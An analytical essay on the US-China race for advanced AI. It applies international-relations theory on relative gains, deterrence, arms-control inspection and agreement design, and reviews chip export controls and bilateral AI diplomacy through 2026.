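Holding back is now safer in both cases. Even for a state with a commanding lead, holding back is better as long as the loser's chance of deterring the winner is above about 63 per cent. If deterrence were certain to work, the only danger left would be a catastrophe. A state that races faces that risk in full, while one that holds back faces it only if its rival cheats.

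A government might still race for wealth or influence, or to avoid being bullied by a rival with dominance below the nuclear level. These aims are serious but, unlike survival, they can be weighed against the risk of disaster. The contest would again resemble ordinary ones, where concern over relative gains blocks some deals but not others.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang doubt that countries will hold back voluntarily, but they also think that a bid for dominance would be disastrous. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under this arrangement, any state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

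They describe a ladder of possible attacks:

1. Spying on the developers.
2. Secret sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missile strikes on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think this already describes the position of the United States and China, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. A data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and insiders or hackers could still damage it.

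The threat favours restraint because a state that races is less likely to finish, and a state that holds back can still act if its rival cheats. A state with a commanding lead had a 93 per cent chance of survival if it raced and 90 per cent if it held back. If it could find and stop half of the cheating that would otherwise be fatal, holding back would raise its chance to 95 per cent and become the safer choice.

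But an attack might start a war. Holding back would no longer be safer if more than about 38 per cent of these attacks led to a war that destroyed the state. President Kennedy thought the chance of the Cuban missile crisis escalating to nuclear war was between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025). Corrupting a data file is a far smaller provocation than putting missiles in Cuba, but a missile strike on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia might not be.

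Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this danger. Governments would tell each other which acts would bring which response, and build large data centres far from cities. They would let inspectors, or AI systems that report only whether a site is complying, confirm that a data centre is running ordinary services. They would also agree not to fortify what they need to keep vulnerable, as the superpowers did with missile defences in the ABM Treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a temporary way of managing AI.

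The most serious objection to this proposal is that nobody may know when to attack. A nuclear power that threatens retaliation can wait until someone attacks it, but a state that relies on sabotage would have to attack a country that had attacked nobody, because it expected that country's AI to become dangerous soon. The decisive advance might be a software improvement that no satellite can see. Hendrycks and colleagues call a voluntary pause toothless because nobody could verify it, but sabotage requires much of the same information. They can fairly reply that spying does not require the other side's consent.

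Secret sabotage also makes a poor deterrent. Training runs often fail for no obvious reason, which Hendrycks and colleagues say gives an attacker useful cover. But a state that doesn't realise it has been attacked learns nothing from it, and one that suspects sabotage may blame a foreign government for an ordinary fault. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, points out that threats to punish limited or deniable attacks are hard to make credible. Such attacks might therefore become common, and each would carry some risk of escalation.

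Mueller's advice on protecting AI projects also conflicts with the proposal, because he lists strengthening and hiding facilities among the ways to prevent an attack, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want facilities to stay exposed. A government worried about its data centres would probably prefer Mueller's advice, and its rival might see the new defences as preparation for a race. *Against racing to AGI* counts preventive war among the main dangers of a race, though it accepts that carefully designed deterrence might be part of an alternative.

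### What happened in simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game that simulates a race to superintelligence. The sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams normally play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which covers about two years, the teams divide up their AI research and choose up to two policies, and they can keep some of their decisions secret. A facilitator decides the results, often with the help of dice. At the end, a dice roll usually determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

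In quite a few games, the side that was behind launched an attack to stop the leader from finishing. Theft of AI models or research secrets was very common. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. No team delayed releasing its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game.

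Katzke and Futerman cite the game in support of their warning, and the losing side's attacks fit it. The cheating fits their argument less well, because they expect rational states to have little reason to break such an agreement.

However, the design of the game limits what we can learn from these results about governments. Its rules gave teams ways to win, including by building up military or cyber power, so players had a reason to race that real leaders may not have. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly to show players how quickly things might change. Their aims included raising awareness of catastrophic risks from AI.

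The evidence also comes from three people who had helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the paper from their recollections, with written records of only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans with an interest in AI, and many of them had to guess how Chinese officials would behave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The games are more useful for suggesting how a race could go wrong than for estimating how often it would.

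The facilitators came to think that good outcomes often require an agreement that protects the independence of whichever countries lose the race. In the survival comparison, such an agreement would raise the loser's chance of surviving and so make both racing and attacking less attractive. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask, as realists would, what would stop the winner from breaking its promise once nobody could resist it. They can only point to technical safeguards and close oversight that rival states have never accepted.

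### Is there a finish line?

It is not clear that an AI race has a finish line. *Against racing to AGI* describes AI progress as a series of levels. AI at level 30 might overpower a country stuck at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. A decisive advantage may therefore require a very large lead, which would be hard to keep if a rival can steal the leader's model. The paper estimates that AI companies are at about level two or three on a five-level scale of security, where only the top level would stop a determined effort by a major state. But it grants that the lead could grow rapidly if AI systems found much more efficient ways to build their successors.

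Even a large lead in AI might not overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about much of this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Fearon argues in his paper that advanced AI will not let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike, or build a perfect defence against them. He reasons that the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its command systems off any network and find other ways to deliver its warheads. He is more worried that AI could help small groups to make biological or chemical weapons, or to turn a society against itself.

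Hendrycks and colleagues are less confident than Fearon that nuclear forces will stay safe from attack. They suggest that AI might make it possible to track submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build an effective missile defence. Fearon's argument is stronger for now, because an attacker would need all these methods to work together the first time, while the defender needs only a few warheads to survive. It is weaker for a country with a small arsenal.

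In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official now at Stanford, questions the idea of a single race. He thinks the United States and China are competing in several fields at once, including the best models, computing power, global standards and the use of AI in factories, vehicles and weapons, and a lead in one need not bring a lead in the others. American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese ones about 10 per cent, but China might do better at spreading cheaper systems around the world and putting AI into machines. Kahl expects an uneven rivalry between two AI powers with no clear winner. He wants Washington to prepare for a long competition and to work with China on the risks they share.

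If Kahl is right, the United States and China will each lead in some fields and have years to respond to each other's gains, which would make cooperation easier. But Kahl bases his view on today's AI, while supporters of racing have in mind a system that does not exist yet. They would say that a superintelligence could also design factories and weapons, so a lead in models would eventually become a lead in everything else. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, is optimistic about AI but doubts that it will give any country a decisive advantage. He thinks countries will also need electricity, manufacturing, and companies and workers who know how to use the technology.

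Some people who promote the race stand to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the fear of China to argue for military partnerships and lighter regulation. It accepts that some supporters of racing are sincere, and their argument is not wrong just because others profit from it. But the profit motive is a reason to ask for evidence before treating the prospect of a decisive advantage as fact.

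Leaders may act on the idea of a decisive AI advantage even if it is false. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might attack. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, and Miles Brundage disagree about how to reduce this danger. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how far the other side has got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is the problem because it makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's solution also depends on openness, and countries that think they are racing for their survival have strong reasons to be secretive.

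Governments might be able to weaken the motive for racing without limiting AI. Each could make its own nuclear forces harder to find and destroy, and promise not to use AI against the other's nuclear command systems. Such promises are hard to verify, but decoys and well-hidden submarines work even if the rival breaks its word. A country confident that its deterrent would survive would have less reason to race for survival or to attack a rival that was ahead.

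## Can agreements be designed to cope with unequal gains?

A state that refuses a deal because its rival would gain more may accept it on different terms. Negotiators can shift some of the rival's gains to that state, compensate it in another field, or let the two sides take turns gaining more.

### The exchange of 1995

In their answer to Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin took up the conditions that Powell and Snidal had identified. They also claimed, too broadly, that relative gains are unlikely to matter much whenever more than two states are involved. They cited Snidal for this, but he had made an exception for small groups of states.

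Mearsheimer had described institutionalism as a theory about cheating. Keohane and Martin answered that states also have to settle on terms, the problem that Fearon modelled in 1998. They thought disputes over terms could make institutions more important, because institutions can help in four ways:

- They can tell members who is gaining what. An alliance, for example, can publish what each member spends on its forces.
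- Members can use this information to even out their gains over time.
- They make reciprocity easier, because states that trade favours need to know what each favour is worth.
- They can supply a focal point, an outcome that negotiators settle on because each expects the others to settle on it too.

Keohane and Martin also argued against realists from one of their own premises, that a state unsure of its rivals has to plan for the worst. Such a state gives up good results to avoid terrible ones, so they argued that realists should value any institution that reduces the uncertainty.

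In *A Realist Reply*, published in the same issue of *International Security*, Mearsheimer argued that institutionalism in this form was no longer a clear alternative to realism, because realism had absorbed it. Keohane and Martin had claimed the opposite, that institutionalism includes realism because it specifies when realist propositions hold. This dispute matters less to a negotiator than whether institutions change what states do.

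Keohane and Martin had some evidence on this question, though not about rivals. They cited Ronald Mitchell's finding that rules on the kinds of tanks that ships may use greatly affected how much oil crews deliberately discharged at sea. John Duffield found that NATO's rules kept its members' conventional forces steadier than the structure of power would explain. Martin had studied the European Community's sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands War of 1982. The sanctions became linked to a dispute over the Community's budget, and she thought they would not have been linked without the Community.

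Mearsheimer had dismissed the Falklands case because he thought nobody in it feared cheating. Keohane and Martin replied that some governments did worry about others profiting from trade with Argentina. But the European Community's members were allies, as were NATO's, so neither case met Mearsheimer's demand for an agreement that fear would have prevented without the institution. Ruggie (1995) added that American leaders after the Second World War had institutional aims of their own when they backed the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and that realists opposed them each time. This shows that leaders believed in institutions, but the United States was also by far the strongest state, so it is hard to separate the effect of the institutions from that of its power.

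Keohane and Martin conceded that institutions will not matter between two states whose interests conflict completely. Their claim that states can change an agreement's terms until the gap in gains is tolerable holds up best, and a simple calculation shows how far that can go.

### Paying the state that gains less

The earlier deal gives A 4 and B 7. If both states have a k of 2, it is worth 4 − 2 × 3 = −2 to A, which refuses. If B hands over 1, A gains 5 and B gains 6, so the deal is worth 5 − 2 × 1 = 3 to A, which accepts. B keeps less than it hoped for, but without the payment it would have had no deal. If B hands over 1.5, each gains 5.5 and both accept whatever the value of k.

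B can usually pay less than that.

| A's k | Smallest payment A will accept |
|---|---|
| 4/3 or less | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1.5 |

However much A fears B, it never needs B to pay it more than 1.5 out of a joint gain of 11. Concern about relative gains does narrow the range of payments both states will accept. If both have a k of 2, they will both sign only if B pays between 0.4 and 2.6. If both have a k of 10, B has to pay between about 1.2 and 1.8. But some payment is always acceptable to both, so a realist who uses Grieco's formula to predict a refusal has to explain what prevents that payment.

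One obstacle is that B can't transfer every kind of gain. If safer AI systems spare B a disaster, B can't give A a share of that safety. It has to offer something else, such as money, and A may want power more. Suppose each state can turn only a tenth of any money into military power, and the only gap A worries about is the one in power. A payment of 1 narrows that gap from 3 to 2.8, and the deal is worth 5 − 2 × 2.8 = −0.6 to A, so A still refuses. B would have to pay about 1.4 to win A over, more than three times the amount it would have to transfer if it could give A power directly.

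The two sides may also disagree about who should pay. In the earlier example of a freeze on AI development, China valued the freeze at 4 to itself and 6 to the United States, so it would ask for a payment of 1. The United States expects to stay well ahead without a freeze, so it values the same freeze at 4 to itself and 6 to China, and would ask China for the same payment. An institution can report what each country has done, but it cannot observe what each would have achieved without the freeze.

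States can also take turns gaining more. Suppose next year's deal reverses this year's and gives A 7 and B 4. At a k of 2, next year's deal is worth −2 to B, so B will be tempted to drop out after taking the larger gain this year. But a third deal that favoured B again would be worth 13 to it, so B should accept the loss of 2 if it sees more than about a 15 per cent chance that A will keep its word. If B minds falling behind but gets no satisfaction from a lead, the third deal is worth only 7 to it and the chance must exceed about 29 per cent. Taking turns works only if neither state can use a temporary lead to overpower the other.

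### What each tool would transfer

Negotiators have proposed or could propose several ways to balance an AI agreement.

| Tool | What changes hands | Who could object |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ceilings | The leader gives up its lead | The country ahead and its AI companies |
| Ceilings in a fixed ratio | The follower gives up its chance to catch up | The country behind |
| Small reciprocal steps | Very little at each step | Critics who think the steps achieve nothing |
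| Links to trade or chips | Market access or computing power | Opponents of chip sales in Congress, and Chinese officials wary of depending on American suppliers |
| Benefit sharing | Money, medicines or access to AI systems | Those who pay, and recipients who fear losing access later |
| A joint laboratory | Models, expertise and computing power | Security officials in both countries |

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American level but settled for 60, which American codebreakers knew from its telegrams it would accept. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, which made Japan's smaller fleet safer near home. The arrangement lasted over a decade, but many Japanese officers resented the lower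 figure, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

Computing power is the obvious thing to limit in AI because governments can count chips. The United States has about 70 per cent of the total and China about 10. If each country could keep no more than a fifth of today's total, the United States would have to switch off most of its machines, while China could double its own. If the limits instead kept the current ratio of seven to one, China would have to accept being far behind. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 suggests that China might settle for a low ratio if the United States accepted limits in an area where China feels exposed, such as missile defence.

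American policy is moving the other way. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that President Trump announced a large expansion of air and missile defences in January 2025. It also describes how a third country can upset equal limits between two others. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, partly because Washington worried that its arsenal would be too small as China's grew.

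A government also can't easily tell why its rival wants a limit. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage. Policymakers have often pursued several at once, as the Nixon administration did in the ABM Treaty. Beijing could therefore mistake a sincere American proposal to cap computing power for a bid for advantage, and Washington could misread a Chinese proposal in the same way.

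Small steps limit what a state can lose if the other side cheats, but they do not make a lopsided deal fairer. If a deal that gives A 4 and B 7 is cut into ten slices, each slice gives A 0.4 and B 0.7, and A refuses the slice for the same reason it refused the whole. Small steps are most useful where each side would take them for its own reasons. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that was the case in November 2024, when the two presidents affirmed that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Each government already intended to follow that policy, and negotiators had settled when and how to announce it. The plan for an incident line in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) is similarly undemanding.

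Such steps are weak evidence that institutions change behaviour, since both governments might have shown the same restraint without them. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) nevertheless treats the nuclear statement as a possible foundation for restraint on more advanced AI. Agreed definitions would help. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, wants a common definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019 and produced three reports on AI terminology. This work develops focal points for agreement without giving either side anything it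 could use as a weapon.

### Links to trade, chips and other benefits

The Falklands case suggests that a state losing on one issue may accept compensation on another, and the United States and China already bargain hard over trade. Amanda Hsiao, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, writes in NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026) that the two countries have entered a tactical truce because each recognises how much the other can still hurt it. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties* calls trade talks "the arms control of the 21st century".

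Advanced chips are the most tempting concession Washington could offer in return for a limit on AI, and also the most dangerous. China wants them, and American controls keep many of them out of its reach, so a small concession might persuade it to agree to a lot. But the chips would also make it easier for China to break the limit. Lower tariffs would be safer, though less valuable to a government worried about its military position. Supplying chips to data centres that inspectors could visit would fall somewhere between the two in risk and value. Members of Congress have introduced bills against sales of advanced chips, and some would object to either kind of chip deal. Brookings lists how the AI dialogue relates to chip controls among the issues that the two sides still have to address.

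Linkage also exposes the safety agreement to trade disputes. Keohane and Martin see it as an advantage that states can punish cheating on one issue by retaliating on another. But withholding accident warnings is a poor way to retaliate, because a government that stopped exchanging them to protest a tariff would put itself in greater danger.

Benefit sharing would compensate a country for holding back on AI by promising it part of what AI produces, such as new medicines, cheap access to powerful systems or money. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) mention it as one thing that might help countries move from threatening each other's AI projects to a verified agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to be able to halt AI development, and they present benefit sharing as a research question. The difficulty is that the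 recipient gives up its own project now for benefits later. A country that depended on access to another's AI would also be easy to coerce, which is the danger at issue in the relative-gains argument.

A state can also make itself less vulnerable to its rival's gains. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience means being able to withstand an attack or an accident. If k reflects the harm a rival's lead could do, better network defences that halved the harm would also halve k. In the deal that gives A 4 and B 7, lowering k from 2 to 1 would be enough for A to sign without any payment.

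### The case for a joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries build their most advanced AI together. They think ordinary disarmament would fail for AI, and call it a "nonstarter", because a country that stops developing AI gives up cures and economic growth along with the weapons, whereas one that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals.

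They then point out that a country can copy an AI model at almost no cost. If the leader gave its model to the follower, the follower would catch up immediately and neither would have a military advantage from a better model. But a promise to share would not be credible, because either country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. They therefore propose a single laboratory, the best in the world, that would give both countries the same technology.

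The laboratory would merge leading companies from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, and recruit the best researchers with high pay. Both governments would put their AI investments into it, so that it soon had more computing power than any competitor. It would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. Each country would get roughly half of the computing power used to run the finished models. Goldstein and Salib think this would remove both the pressure to cut corners on safety and the danger that one country would dominate the other.

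In Grieco's terms, the plan is attractive because it aims at equal shares, which both states accept at any k. But it reaches equality by taking away the American lead. Goldstein and Salib's argument that a country loses nothing by sharing applies only to the model. A chip that is running the Chinese version cannot run the American one at the same time. If the United States has 70 units of the world's computing power and China 10, an equal split leaves each with 40. China's share would quadruple, and the United States would lose more than two-fifths of its own. Those figures cover all AI computing, not just the power that runs finished models, so they are only a rough guide. The plan still needs this transfer because, as Goldstein and Salib warn, the best model is little use to a country with 10,000 times less computing power than its rival.

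The credibility problem also arises with a joint laboratory, because researchers would take home what they learned there and either government could use it in a secret project. Goldstein and Salib rely on the laboratory staying ahead of everyone else, which requires each government to know that the other is not diverting money and chips. The governments would therefore need verification, though perhaps of a looser kind than a freeze requires. A cheat would have to beat the best-funded project in the world to gain an advantage, whereas under a freeze it would only have to slightly exceed the ceiling.

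Security officials on both sides would object to a joint laboratory that mixed their best researchers with the rival's. American companies would lose control of their most valuable work, and the Chinese Communist Party would have to tolerate an institution it did not fully control. Countries outside the arrangement, such as Japan or India, would also have a grievance, because the laboratory could help both the friendly power and the threatening one pull further ahead of them. Washington would have to compensate its allies or exclude them. The proposal usefully shows what equal terms might look like, but two governments that distrust each other seem unlikely to choose it before they have managed something smaller.

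### Inspection and its price

All but the most modest of these arrangements depend on knowing what the other side is doing. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom obtain that knowledge. They don't think fear of cheating is a sufficient explanation, because with enough monitoring each side could prove its compliance and neither would need to trust the other.

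Their explanation is that inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a military base has no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Any agreement has to be transparent enough to expose cheating without giving the inspecting side too great a military advantage. Sometimes no level of inspection satisfies both conditions.

A simplified version of their model, with made-up numbers, shows the conflict. Suppose two states would each be 10 better off with an arms limit than in an arms race. Secretly building a forbidden weapon costs 2 and has a one-in-five chance of producing something worth 40, so a state that cheats can expect to gain 6 before counting any loss from the limit ending. It loses the 10 from the limit if the weapon appears or if the other state catches it beforehand. Cheating is therefore worthwhile unless the chance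 of being caught beforehand is at least 50 per cent.

Suppose also that satellites and spies alone would provide a 20 per cent chance of detection, and that every extra ten points gained by inspection reveal secrets worth 2 to the inspecting state if it abandons the deal and uses them. Raising the chance to 50 per cent would then reveal secrets worth 6. The inspecting state gains more than that from the limit, so it has no reason to abandon the deal. If every ten points revealed secrets worth 4, it could gain 12 by abandoning the deal, so the other state would refuse to let the inspectors in.

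Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three different cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had little left to hide, because it thought the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed militarily weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover its own weaknesses. Limits on battleships worked best because spies could confirm them without inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside, and allowed inspections only when they thought these would reveal little else. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in these three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

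Domestic politics could explain many of these failures, since American hawks, for example, often opposed arms agreements with Moscow. Coe and Vaynman argue that the hawks were hard to satisfy because each side refused the inspections that would have reassured the other side's hawks. This is convincing where negotiators fought over access, but less so where leaders did not want a limit at any level of transparency, as may have been true of Germany in the 1930s.

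AI makes the conflict worse because its military and civilian uses are mixed, a problem Vaynman and Volpe discuss in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). The same data centre might train a model for the army and serve banks and hospitals, so an inspector looking for the military work could also learn about the civilian work. American companies would fear that inspections could expose their model weights and methods. China might fear that inspectors would find out how it had obtained restricted chips, and that Washington would then cut off the supply.

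### Can inspectors check AI without learning its secrets?

Researchers have tried to resolve this conflict with devices that check compliance without revealing the evidence. Suppose inspectors want to know whether a data centre has trained a model above an agreed size. The operator keeps a sealed record of the computing work. A machine that both governments have examined repeats a random sample of that work and reports only whether the record is accurate. The inspectors never see the model, the training data or the customers.

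*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking rules on large AI projects. Some rely on security features built into chips, others on separate devices attached to the chips, and the rest on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance, but that many of the tools still need to be built or thoroughly tested. Barnett and Scher's 2025 agenda of about 400 research questions also treats monitoring known computing power as an unsolved problem.

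If these tools worked, they would ease the conflict between transparency and security at known sites, because inspectors could be surer of the answer to their question while learning less about everything else. But each side would then worry that the other had tampered with the machine or hidden a way into it. The tools also wouldn't help governments find undeclared data centres. For that, governments would need satellites, electricity records and an account of where chips had gone, all of which involve ordinary spying or access to commercial secrets.

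Governments could develop the tools for an agreement before deciding whether to sign one. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In response to that debate, Institute for Progress (2026) recommended using the bilateral dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and having national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes a similar programme, which would speed up verification technology for "mutually distrustful parties" while extending the American lead over China.

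Those two aims partly conflict. A longer lead might give Washington more bargaining power and more time to deal with the risks. But it would also make any freeze less attractive to Beijing, which would have to accept a larger gap, and might persuade Chinese officials that the offer of joint verification was meant to keep them behind.

*Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), a RAND paper summarized on the discussion site Society Speaks, has a similar premise. It argues that keeping open the possibility of working with China later serves American interests, and proposes five lines of effort for doing so. This is easy to reconcile with realism. A plan made in advance gives the rival nothing until the government decides to use it, and a government that waited for a disaster before designing an agreement would have to negotiate in a hurry.

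Inspections also require agencies that can carry them out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that even when leaders want to cooperate, little will follow without agencies that can test models, define thresholds and act on the results. It says that neither country has a mature system for doing this with advanced AI, and that American agencies lose many of their leaders whenever the presidency changes hands. The paper accepts that mistrust and rivalry are the main obstacles, though not the only ones.

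Uncertainty caused by a new leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). But both sides must first want a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* observes that much of the discussion of arms control concerns the technical problem of proving compliance without helping spies, although today's adversaries do not seem seriously open to a deal.

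Sceptics of arms control also doubt that violations would be punished even if inspectors found them. National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it goes on observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, a rival that knows this can cheat even when it expects to be caught. In the arms limit example, a state stays honest only because it would lose 10 if the deal ended. If it thought there was only an even chance that the other side would respond, its expected loss would be no more than 5, and it would gain by cheating however good the inspectors were.

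## What have Washington and Beijing done about AI since 2022?

Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China, and China has tried to learn to do without them. The two governments have also agreed on a statement about nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue, a channel for reporting AI incidents and an unwritten understanding about military decisions, but they have not agreed to limit anything that either of them is building.

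### The contest over chips and models

Until September 2022, Washington had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in important technologies. That month Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that the United States should seek "as large of a lead as possible" in the most advanced chips. A defensive realist could have recommended the old aim. The new one sounds like something Mearsheimer would recommend, though Sullivan applied it to only a few technologies. Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the best AI chips, or the machines for making them, without a licence.

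Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with slower versions that fell just inside the rules. Washington tightened the rules in October 2023 to cover those versions, but Chinese companies had already bought many of them. DeepSeek says it trained the model behind its early 2025 breakthrough on about 2,000 of these chips.

The Trump administration kept the goal of staying ahead in AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled *Winning the Race*, opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan recommended enforcing the chip controls more strictly, exporting American AI systems to friendly countries, and resisting Chinese influence in international bodies.

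On chip sales, though, the administration changed its policy several times. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. In July it allowed them again, and in December Trump agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200. Then in November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to limit Chinese companies' renting of American chips in other countries. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power (*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, The National Law Review, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units on the government's scale. An H200 counts for a little under 16,000, so a Chinese company could still rent about 760 of them, far fewer than a leading developer uses.

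American companies also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models by distillation, which means asking a strong model huge numbers of questions and training another model on its answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. If the accusations are true, China has been gaining from American research without any agreement, and export controls on chips do little to stop it.

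Each government also wants to shape international rules. Three days after the American plan appeared, China's premier, Li Qiang, used an annual conference in Shanghai to propose a World AI Cooperation Organization based in the city, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. At the same conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The United States has gathered its own partners through Pax Silica, a declaration on supply chains. The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026) counts the declaration among the signs of growing American pressure on China. These groups resemble the bounded orders that Mearsheimer expects the two powers to lead, though so far they bind their members loosely.

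### From Geneva to Beijing

Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their delegations held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

The United States and China took some small cooperative steps in 2024. Each co-sponsored the other's non-binding UN resolution on AI, and in November Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

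Trump's return to office interrupted this limited cooperation. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which China signed, and the new administration held no formal AI dialogue with Beijing until September 2026.

The revival began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), he and Xi agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. In Washington, The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and no change in the strategic competition. The two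 judgements are compatible, because the leaders had agreed to talk but had not yet settled an agenda.

### Why scientists kept working together

American and Chinese researchers kept writing papers together while official talks were stalled, partly because they seldom need help from diplomats. A professor in Pittsburgh and a former student in Hangzhou can work on a paper without any agreement between their governments, and both benefit from publishing it.

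The relative-gains argument is also a weak objection to open research. Once a paper is public, the Chinese government can read it whether or not a Chinese scientist helped to write it. By refusing to collaborate, the American author would lose a good partner and deny China very little. In an official dialogue, by contrast, each side wants something that the other has not published.

Governments have considered relative gains when sponsoring research. The 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation between American and Chinese agencies lapsed in August 2024. When the two governments renewed it that December, they limited it to basic research, and Washington stressed that it would not help to develop critical and emerging technologies. Universities continued their own projects in the meantime.

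Unofficial contacts survived for a similar reason. Participants can discuss a proposal without committing their governments to it, so neither government loses face or bargaining power if the discussion fails. In July 2025, while the governments were not holding AI talks, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Shanghai and called for internationally agreed red lines for AI. But unofficial contacts cannot replace official talks, because scientists can't enforce the red lines they recommend and much of the most advanced work takes place inside companies that no longer publish their methods.

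### The dialogue and the incident channel

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who already led trade negotiations with China, took charge of the new talks on AI. At a meeting with Chinese officials before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Americans proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

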